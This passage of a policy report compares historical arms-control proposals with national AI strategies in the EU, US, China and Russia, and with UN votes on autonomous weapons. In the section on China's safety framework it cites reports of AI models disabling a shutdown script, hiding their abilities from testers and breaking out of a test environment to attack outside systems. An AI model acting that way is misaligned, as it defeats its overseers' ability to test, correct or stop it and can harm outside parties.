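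In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) attributes the failure partly to the Soviet Union's refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions. Whether better terms would have changed the outcome is disputed. Baruch had added the clause on the veto to an earlier American plan, and President Truman told him not to give up the weapon until others could no longer arm. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, before either side had proposed anything, so a more generous American offer might also have failed.

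### Missile defence from 1967 to 1972

In 1967 the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot missiles down. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, US defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed limiting such systems. He argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the idea because he considered defence moral and attack immoral.

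Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them two defensive sites with up to a hundred interceptors at each. By then, the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles, and the United States had started building a defence of its own. Soviet negotiators had come to want an early deal on defences alone, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well, so a five-year freeze on launchers accompanied the treaty.

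One explanation is that the Soviet government negotiated because it feared the American programme, which Soviet engineers expected to produce a better system. Another is that American and Soviet scientists, who had been meeting privately for years, persuaded Soviet officials that defences would prolong the arms race. The programme and the meetings overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. In either case, the Soviet government became more willing to accept limits after it had narrowed the gap in offensive missiles.

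The Soviet Union later built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. By then Russia was much weaker, and the United States wanted defences against other countries' missiles. A stronger state's lawful withdrawal from an agreement can harm the weaker state as much as cheating would.

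### Russia's information-security resolution

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN that "information weapons" could have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. His draft resolution asked states to consider legal regimes to ban the most dangerous of these weapons. Russia had defaulted on its debts a month earlier, while American companies dominated computing and the US armed forces were preparing to wage war through computer networks.

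The General Assembly adopted a weaker text in December without a vote. It dropped the proposed ban and asked governments for their views. The United States thought it was too early to write general principles and preferred cooperation against computer crime. In 2005, when a version of the resolution first came to a recorded vote, the United States cast the only vote against it.

Russia had a clear interest in restraining a stronger rival, but this was probably not its only motive. Its idea of information security covered political content as well as attacks on computers, so Western governments suspected that it wanted international approval for censorship.

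The talks eventually produced voluntary rules, which experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on in 2015. One rule discouraged attacks on critical infrastructure. In December of that year, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If the charges are correct, Russia broke a rule it had helped to write, after being the first state to ask for restraint.

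### Weapons in space

Russia and China first outlined a treaty against weapons in space in June 2002, the same month that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. They presented a full draft in 2008. It would have prohibited placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites, but not developing or testing ground-based anti-satellite missiles. It also contained no means of verification.

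The United States was well ahead in space technology and more dependent on satellites than any other country. Moscow and Beijing feared that it would put missile interceptors in orbit. China had shown in January 2007 that it could destroy a satellite with a ground-launched missile. Their draft treaty would have limited what they feared most and left China's new capability largely alone. Washington rejected it for this reason and because it lacked verification provisions, and rejected a revised draft in 2014 on similar grounds.

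In 2022 the United States, by contrast, promised not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests and asked other states to do the same. The UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed. The promise served American interests, since the United States had already carried out such tests and gave up little by stopping, but it also addressed a real danger, because the tests scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites.

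### China's pledge and its refusal to join talks

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and proposed a world summit to abolish them. In 1994 it offered the other four recognised nuclear powers a treaty under which none of the five would use nuclear weapons first against another, and it renewed the proposal in 2024. The United States has declined, partly because its allies rely on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

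China gave up little when it pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because its few bombs could not have disarmed the United States in a first strike. The pledge may still be sincere, since for decades China kept its arsenal small and probably stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but inspectors cannot verify what a government would do in a war.

China has been less willing to limit the number of its weapons. In 2020 the United States pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia. China had roughly 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. China's arsenal has since roughly doubled, and in 2025 Beijing again called three-way talks unreasonable.

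Chinese officials argue that the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. A small force also depends on concealment, so inspections could expose it to attack. American critics suspect that China wants to finish its build-up. These explanations are compatible, and all of them predict that China will refuse limits while the gap in arsenals is wide.

China's position on nuclear testing also depended on timing. In 1963, a year before testing its first bomb, it denounced the treaty that banned most tests. It signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but only after completing a last series of tests.

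### How the cases fit the predictions

The table lists the proposals with the prediction from international relations theory that each fits best.

| Proposal | Proposer's position | What it would have limited | Response | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague, 1899 | Russia: behind in artillery, ahead in soldiers | Growth of forces and budgets, new weapons | Other powers refused | Partly preserving a lead |
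| Hague, 1907 | Britain: ahead at sea | Growth of armaments | Germany and Russia refused | Preserving a lead; refusing a freeze |
| Washington, 1921 | United States: strongest builder | Capital ships | Britain and Japan accepted; Japan later left | Preserving a lead |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States: only nuclear power | All dangerous nuclear activity | Soviet Union refused | Preserving a lead; refusing a freeze |
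| Soviet counter-proposal, 1946 | Soviet Union: no bomb yet | Existing bombs, all of them American | United States refused | Binding the strong |
| Missile defence, 1967 | United States: ahead in missiles, behind in deployed defences | Missile defences | Soviet Union refused, then signed in 1972 | Refusing a freeze, until the gap narrowed |
| Information security, 1998 | Russia: behind | Information weapons | United States resisted; UN adopted a weaker text | Binding the strong |
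| Weapons in space, 2008 | Russia and China: behind | Weapons in orbit | United States refused | Binding the strong |
| No first use, from 1964 | China: far behind | First use of nuclear weapons | United States declined | Binding the strong |
| Three-way nuclear talks, 2020 | United States: far ahead of China | Numbers of nuclear weapons | China refused | Refusing a freeze |

Weaker states have readily proposed rules that would bind stronger ones, but the stronger side rejected or diluted every proposal in the table. The limits that took legal effect, on battleships and missile defences, began as American proposals. This matches Ikenberry's view that the strong state has to make the offer. Trager goes further, arguing that powerful states generally refuse any arms control that would weaken them.

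The battleship and missile-defence treaties suggest that this claim is too strong, because both restricted the United States. But each limited weapons that the country might not have funded anyway. Voters had turned against Wilson's agenda before the battleship treaty, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American missile defence.

The prediction that followers refuse a freeze fits Germany in 1907, the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1967, and China in 2020. Japan in 1922 is the clearest exception, and Russia's offer in 1898 also contradicts it. Both governments expected racing to be ruinously expensive or to leave them further behind, and these expectations explain their choices better than the size of the gap does. Russia's change of mind by 1907 also supports this explanation, although its new priorities after the war with Japan may also explain the change.

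Leading states have proposed limits that would have preserved their advantage, and Britain in 1907 is the clearest example. But the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that a very large lead can also make a state less willing to accept limits. By 2002 the United States had more to gain from building missile defences freely than from holding Russia to a shared limit.

There is less evidence on compliance, because most of the proposals never became agreements. Japan lawfully withdrew from the interwar naval treaties when it wanted to catch up, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it was far ahead. The Soviet Union violated that treaty, and also violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by running a large secret weapons programme. These examples show that weakness does not guarantee compliance, but they are too few to show whether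 weaker states cheat more often.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Famous arms limitation proposals are unrepresentative, because historians pay more attention to those that led to a treaty, a conference or a public quarrel than to the many that governments ignored. For example, few people outside the field know that the Soviet Union proposed in 1927 that all states abolish their armed forces.

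Studying only successful proposals could give a misleading picture of which states propose arms limits. Suppose weaker states made 100 proposals and leaders made 20, and ten from each group succeeded. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that both groups were equally likely to propose limits, although weaker states had made five times as many proposals. A proper test would need a list of every proposal, including the failures, and a count of the years in which weaker states proposed nothing.

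It is also hard to decide which state was weaker. In 1898 Russia had Europe's largest army but some of its slowest-firing guns. In 1967 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles but ahead in deployed missile defences. Anyone who favours one of the theories can therefore choose the measure that makes a case fit. The safest choice is to compare the states in the technology that the proposal would have limited, but this is hard to do when a proposal covers several technologies.

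AI capability is also harder to count than battleships or missile silos. Muraviev faced a similar difficulty with new inventions, and preferred to limit soldiers and budgets rather than how fast a gun could fire. A ceiling on computing power resembles his approach, and like his limits, it would not stop technical progress.

The artillery race shows how much a government could hide even when the weapon was a physical object. France paid for its new gun from an account supposedly for demolishing the fortifications of Paris, and worked on other designs partly to mislead German spies. Germany later built a new gun using the barrel, wheels and axle of its old one, and gave it a name suggesting a minor modification. French intelligence noticed quickly, but an inspector counting guns might have seen no change. A developer that replaced a model with a much better one on the same chips would be even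 harder to catch.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that governments control nuclear weapons themselves, while private companies lead the development of AI. A government that promised restraint would first have to impose it on those companies. It would also save much less public money than governments saved by not building battleships, because private investors pay for most frontier development in the United States. Russia proposed a limit and Japan accepted one partly to save money, whereas governments that slowed AI would mainly be giving up economic growth.

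## Regulation-led and military-led national strategies compared

Governments differ in how much legal power they have over AI developers and in how far they treat AI as a weapon. A regulation-led national AI strategy relies mainly on binding rules for developers and users, while a military-led one has use by the armed forces as its main aim or instrument. Trailing in AI capability does not by itself lead a state to choose regulation. The European Union, the usual example of a regulation-led strategy, is far behind the frontier, but so is Russia, which has put its armed forces first.

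Official documents are the most direct evidence of what each government intends, although governments also write them to persuade. This section compares each government's stated aim, its binding rules, the role of its armed forces, who may stop an AI system, and its attitude to international limits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts the strictest duties on the most dangerous uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Companies that sell or use high-risk systems, for example to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must manage the risks and arrange for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which increase once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

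Smuha writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* that the EU adopted its AI Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights where existing law did not, and because it feared that its member states would each adopt different rules. Neither motive has much to do with the AI race between the United States and China.

The European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (SpringLex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024). A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

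The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases this exemption partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. If an army and a hospital use the same system, the Act still applies to the hospital's use. According to the law blog Verfassungsblog, it will be hard to distinguish national security from ordinary public security, such as policing. European armies are free to adopt AI, which the Commission listed among the priorities for European defence in 2025.

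In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those on AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also softens companies' duty to train their staff in AI and extends some concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones.

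The Omnibus also made parts of the law stricter. It banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in regulation. The Omnibus postponed duties for particular uses of AI, but developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025.

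The EU favours common international rules for AI. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which addresses human rights and democracy but excludes national defence. Neither the convention nor the AI Act limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI.

### The United States

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats winning the AI race as imperative for both security and the economy. The plan also calls for removing burdensome regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

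The United States has no general federal AI law, but some states have their own. California, home to several of the leading developers, requires the largest ones to take steps against serious risks. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the resulting conflict between the federal government and the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. President Trump then ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models.

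The Pentagon's own AI strategy, issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026, is much closer to the military-led type. He wanted an "AI-first" force whose units would get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfect alignment, in which a system may not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. The armed forces did have some rules of their own, though. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons had required people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

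Hegseth also told officials to write contracts that let the armed forces use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to exclude it from defence work. He was using the government's power as a customer to press Anthropic to loosen its limits on use. The European Commission, by contrast, could use its legal powers to impose stricter limits on developers.

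For civilian systems, the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order led to a framework for federal review of frontier models. Advocacy organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was confidential and asked the president to publish it.

In September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check those controls, hiring an outside auditor, and appointing a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord allows that these steps might later become law.

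*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under it, the company that built a system decides whether to stop it. Trump's remarks at the signing were closer to the Action Plan than to a call for a slowdown. He expected the contest to have one winner and probably no second place.

In February 2026, the US delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology instead, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

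### China

In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. It has since regulated AI in small steps, starting with recommendation algorithms, synthetic video and generative AI services. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time.

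Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules. But the rules cover services offered to the public in China, and exempt systems that a company or laboratory develops and uses without releasing them. A developer could therefore train a much more powerful model without coming under these rules, as long as it didn't release the model.

China has continued to modernise its military alongside its civilian rules. The 2017 plan encouraged military and civilian developers to share their results, and a 2019 defence white paper described warfare as becoming "intelligentised". The German research institute GIGA lists China and Russia among the autocracies combining AI with military and surveillance capabilities.

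China's most detailed statement on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the direction of the internet regulator. The framework makes innovation the first priority and calls for regulators to tolerate mistakes in controlled trials (sandboxes). It also calls for prompt action against threats to human survival and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

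TC260 takes the loss of control over AI seriously and describes how it might begin. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked outside systems. It also warns that AI has started to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. None of the five principles in its framework limits the pace of development, although TC260 wants research into common rules for catastrophic risks.

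The law scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. The previous version had a similar standing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading technical bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to that earlier version, and suggested that it could become a foundation for later policy.

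Some of the guidance may soon become binding. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, three Chinese ministries and agencies had already issued a policy requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

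The framework also reflects China's position behind the United States. TC260 counts it as an AI safety risk when countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. An American official would probably call the same controls a safety measure. The two governments could therefore agree that advanced AI is dangerous but disagree about whether limiting China's access to chips makes it safer.

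China's foreign ministry has repeated the country's support for international AI governance led by the United Nations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That position commits China to very little until someone specifies what the rules would limit.

### Russia

Russia's national AI strategy, which President Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, is largely a civilian document. It aims for economic growth, national security and a leading position in AI. One of its targets is to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop by 2030. If that figure refers to the precision commonly used to train AI models, about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would meet the target. Leading American developers use many times that number.

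Russia gives military use of AI a priority that its strategy does not show. In 2022 the defence ministry created a department for AI in weapons, and Russia has since formed a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. The war in Ukraine has given the military urgent reasons to use AI to recognise targets and to guide drones whose signals have been jammed, tasks that do not require a frontier model.

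Russia has mostly relied on voluntary codes and special exemptions for civilian AI. A 2020 law lets companies test new technology under looser rules, and the government can suspend a company's permission to take part. Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

### A range between two types

| | European Union | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Trustworthy AI in a single market | Global dominance | Innovation first, under human control | Growth, security and a leading position |
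| Binding rules | AI Act, with some duties delayed | Some state laws, no general federal law | Many rules on public services | Few rules specific to AI |
| Armed forces | Outside the Act, left to member states | Rapid adoption of commercial models | Modernisation alongside civilian rules | Main practical priority |
| Who may stop a system | Commission and national authorities | Mostly the developer | Regulators, for public services | Government, for special trials |
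| International limits | Favours common rules outside defence | Rejects global governance | Favours UN-led governance | Opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons |

National AI strategies range from regulation-led to military-led. The EU is close to the regulation-led end and Russia to the military-led end, although European countries also buy military AI and Russia also has civilian policies. The American strategy is harder to place because it relies mainly on private industry, which the government wants to free from regulation and then use for defence.

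China's strategy is both regulation-led and military-led, which is possible because its rules and its armed forces mostly deal with different systems. A chatbot developer has to register a public service with regulators, while the army follows its own procedures. Europe has the same separation, because the AI Act leaves military systems to national governments. A country's civilian regulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to limits on weapons.

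The best-known classification of AI policies has no category for military use. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American system market-driven, the European one rights-driven and the Chinese one state-driven, based on who has most influence over technology and whose interests the rules protect. These categories explain well why a European regulator asks about discrimination and a Chinese one about public opinion. But Russia has no obvious place among them, and the United States can be market-driven at home while the Pentagon pursues an AI-first force.

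Wenlong Li has criticised such categories for hiding the difference between written rules and their enforcement, as well as conflicts within each country. The American dispute over state laws is one such conflict. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, adds a fourth group, the "middle powers", to the United States, China and the EU.

### Four groups of national strategies

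*How countries write their AI futures*, a wider comparison by Antoine and Chalmers, also finds that countries don't fall into American, European and Chinese camps. They analysed the most recent national AI strategy of each of 56 countries in a database they helped to found. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They compared meaning rather than counting keywords, so two strategies could be similar even if they used different words.

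Antoine and Chalmers combined the scores into two measures. One compares a text's emphasis on ethics and regulation with its emphasis on growth and innovation, and the other measures its emphasis on practical goals such as better public services. They then grouped countries with similar scores on all eight themes.

| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation), the largest | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
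| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Greece, Singapore |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members appear in all four groups even though the same AI Act binds them, so what a government emphasises in its strategy is evidently a poor guide to which laws its developers must obey. A country's group also depends on which document is classified. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and note that the White House's shorter proposals of March 2026 would have put the country in a different group.

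None of the study's eight themes concerns defence, so it could not have found a military-led group. It is more useful for testing whether trailing in AI goes with an interest in regulation. Nearly all of the 56 countries are far behind the frontier, yet their strategies vary widely. The largest group does give weight to ethics and regulation, so trailing countries may be modestly more inclined to regulate. However, only the United States and China are near the frontier, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

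### Whether weakness leads to regulation

The best argument that trailing makes a state more willing to cooperate on AI safety is based on market access. A state too far behind to influence frontier AI by building it can still set conditions for selling it. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so an American developer would rather comply than leave. Strict rules on frontier models also burden Europe less than they would the United States, because few European companies build such models.

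Late in the negotiations on the AI Act, governments that hoped to have a successful AI developer became less keen to regulate such companies, which supports this reasoning. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had recently gained a promising developer in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

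The argument is a better explanation of how the EU can use regulation than of why it chose to regulate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before most politicians had heard of frontier models. Most of the Act's provisions concern uses such as hiring, and they bind European companies as much as American ones. Using market access as leverage also requires a large market. Russia's market is much smaller than the EU's, and sanctions have already driven many Western companies out of it.

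The Omnibus is evidence against the idea that falling behind makes a government regulate more. European politicians had worried for years about the continent's weak technology companies, and the EU responded partly by making its rules easier to follow. The Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The official justification for the Omnibus mentions innovation but rests more on the missing standards, so catching up was probably one of several reasons. Parliament and the member states restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove.

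China's record is also hard to reconcile with the idea. It has added rules while its best models have stayed within months of the American ones, and it has far more to lose from strict regulation than Europe does. The Chinese government did soften its 2023 generative AI measures with industry in mind, making the final version considerably milder than the first draft and exempting research.

Comparisons between governments in roughly the same position in the AI race are even more informative. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States led the race on both dates, so its lead cannot explain the change. Japan and South Korea are both well behind the frontier and depend on the United States for their security. Japan's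 2025 AI law includes no penalties for companies, while South Korea's, in force since January 2026, includes them.

These cases suggest that a country's rank in AI capability has at most an indirect effect. It influences how many local companies a rule would hurt and whether the government thinks those companies could still catch up. A government whose developers hope to compete has a reason to regulate lightly, whatever its rank.

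### Legal tradition, threats and industry

Legal tradition explains much of the difference between the EU and the others. The EU has broad powers over its internal market and few over defence, so it would probably act through regulation even if it led the world in AI. In 2006 it adopted strict rules on chemicals, an industry where European companies were among the world's leaders. China's rules follow its own tradition of controlling what the public can read and see. But because traditions change slowly, they cannot explain why the EU delayed part of its AI law only two years after adopting it.

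The threats a state perceives better explain its military priorities. Russia is at war. Israel also faces armed enemies, and it has what Chatham House calls a highly securitised AI strategy, with investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare. Many other middle powers worry more about depending on American cloud companies, so they pay for their own data centres.

A sense of threat can also lead to more regulation. According to Outlook India, China's minister of state security warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. The same fear could justify buying military AI, restricting foreign models or supporting an international limit, so knowing that a government feels threatened isn't enough to predict which of these it will choose.

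Industry interests could explain the timing of several changes, including the French and German position in 2023 and the milder final version of China's rules. GIGA notes that countries with permissive rules are likely to attract more business, but at a greater risk of misuse. But companies do not always get what they want. California has regulated frontier developers although many of them are based there, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal that several large technology companies had supported.

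The three explanations overlap, and four governments are too few to separate them. Threat perception seems to best explain the role of the armed forces. The EU's legal powers explain why its main document is a regulation, and industry interests help to explain when governments loosen their rules. A state's rank in frontier AI adds little to these explanations.

### What domestic rules would contribute to a slowdown

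A government that already regulates AI would find some parts of an international agreement easier to carry out. It has officials who understand the technology, a legal definition of a powerful model and a procedure for getting information from developers. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, resembles the ceilings on computing power that Finke examines. These advantages do not make a government more willing to accept a limit on a technology in which it still hopes to compete.

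The EU's powers would not be enough to stop the race, because they mostly concern access to its market. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, the developer could keep improving it in the United States. Most of the leading developers are based there, but the accord of September 2026 gives the federal government no power to halt their work. An American president would probably need a new law from Congress to keep a promise of a slowdown for long. Chinese regulators have clear powers over public services, and the Communist Party has informal influence over companies, but outsiders would struggle to check how either was used.

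A slowdown based on the EU's or China's civilian rules would not cover models that only the armed forces use, and a developer could continue its work under a defence contract. The United States and China would each have reason to fear that the other was using this route, so negotiators would have to decide whether inspectors could also enter military data centres.

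## Votes and declarations on military AI

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All 193 members can vote, which allows a much broader comparison than the strategies of four governments. Most states that trail in frontier AI vote for the resolutions, but most of the opponents, including Russia and Israel, also trail, so the votes don't clearly show that trailing makes a state more cooperative. The opponents differ from the supporters more often in their armed forces and wars than in their AI models.

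### Four years of voting

The Assembly votes on disarmament in two stages. Its First Committee, in which every member has a seat, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The two totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes or change their position, and news reports often confuse them.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) includes the roll call for that year's vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists states by name for the December 2025 vote. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the First Committee's count from a month earlier. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports the October 2026 vote, which was probably the committee's.

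| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Assembly | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11, including China |
| December 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| November 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
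| October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9, including China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |

None of the first three resolutions limited any weapon. In 2023 the UN General Assembly acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns" (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York. In 2025 it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate rules for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

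The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025 and 2026. Its lead in frontier AI cannot explain the switch, because it led throughout. The switch probably resulted from the change of president in January 2025. India moved in the other direction, from opposing the resolution in 2023 to abstaining in 2024.

Six of the fifteen states that abstained in 2024 were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others fear that they could be next, so they have reason to avoid limits on their use of military AI. But by December 2025 only Poland of the six was still abstaining, although the danger from Russia remained. Fear of attack can therefore explain a government's caution about such a resolution, but it does not determine how the government votes.

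In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control of those systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France had voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, so they were less willing to support a demand that applied directly to their own arsenals. But Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, so they may follow the resolution's rule despite voting against it.

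### Treaty support and military strength

Some states that voted for the 2024 resolution oppose a treaty. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, classifies governments by what they have said about binding rules. According to *The Political Landscape* (2025), it counted 129 states in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. Five of the 12 opponents had voted for the resolution: Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Of the other seven, Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against it, and Estonia, India, Israel and Poland had abstained.

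The next table compares these positions with AI and military capability. The United States counts as the leader in AI, China as the close follower and every other state as a distant follower. The table divides distant followers by whether their military budget was among the world's fifteen largest in 2024, as ranked by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. "Opposed" refers to the 12 states the monitor lists as opponents, and the last column combines supporters with undecided states.

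| Group | States | Opposed to a binding treaty | In favour or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: United States | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close follower: China | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distant followers among the fifteen largest military spenders | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| All other distant followers | 180 | 3 | 177 |

Eight of the 13 distant followers with large military budgets (62 per cent) oppose a treaty, compared with less than 2 per cent of the rest. The eight are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia and South Korea. The three opponents among the rest are Belarus, Estonia and North Korea. North Korea may be in the wrong group because it publishes no reliable figures for its military spending.

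The comparison is only descriptive. Alliances could explain part of the pattern, since six of the opponents are treaty allies of the United States and two are allies of Russia. However, Germany and Italy are American allies with large budgets and are not among the opponents. Money is also a crude measure of military strength. Türkiye, for example, is outside the top fifteen but exports armed drones to many countries, and it abstained in both 2024 and 2025.

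The table is even weaker evidence about AI capability, because only two states are near the frontier and they are on different sides. It does show that the group of distant followers is too broad to be useful here. Britain and Kiribati both trail in frontier AI, but only Britain has an arms industry that could build autonomous weapons.

### Russia, Pakistan and other exceptions

Russia is far behind in frontier AI and is the most determined opponent of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its delegate said in 2023 that the resolution would undermine work already done under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). That can't be the whole explanation, since Russia later obstructed negotiations under the CCW itself. A ban could deprive it of weapons it is developing and may already be using in Ukraine.

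Russia takes the opposite position on weapons in space, where it is behind the United States. At the same meeting in December 2025, the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to call for work on the Russian and Chinese draft treaty against such weapons. Russia's standing in each technology is a better guide to its preferences than its general rank in AI.

North Korea is poor and has no frontier developer, but it also wants the weapons. A week before the CCW parties met in November 2026, it boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI. Belarus probably opposes a treaty largely because Russia is its closest ally, although it does not always vote with Russia. In December 2025 Belarus abstained on a broader resolution on military AI that Russia voted against.

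Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, but it has called for a treaty covering the development, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. India, its stronger rival, considers a treaty premature and is investing in such weapons. A ban on development would restrain India more than Pakistan. Pakistan's position therefore fits the prediction that weaker states want rules that bind stronger ones, though the stronger state here is India rather than the leader in frontier AI.

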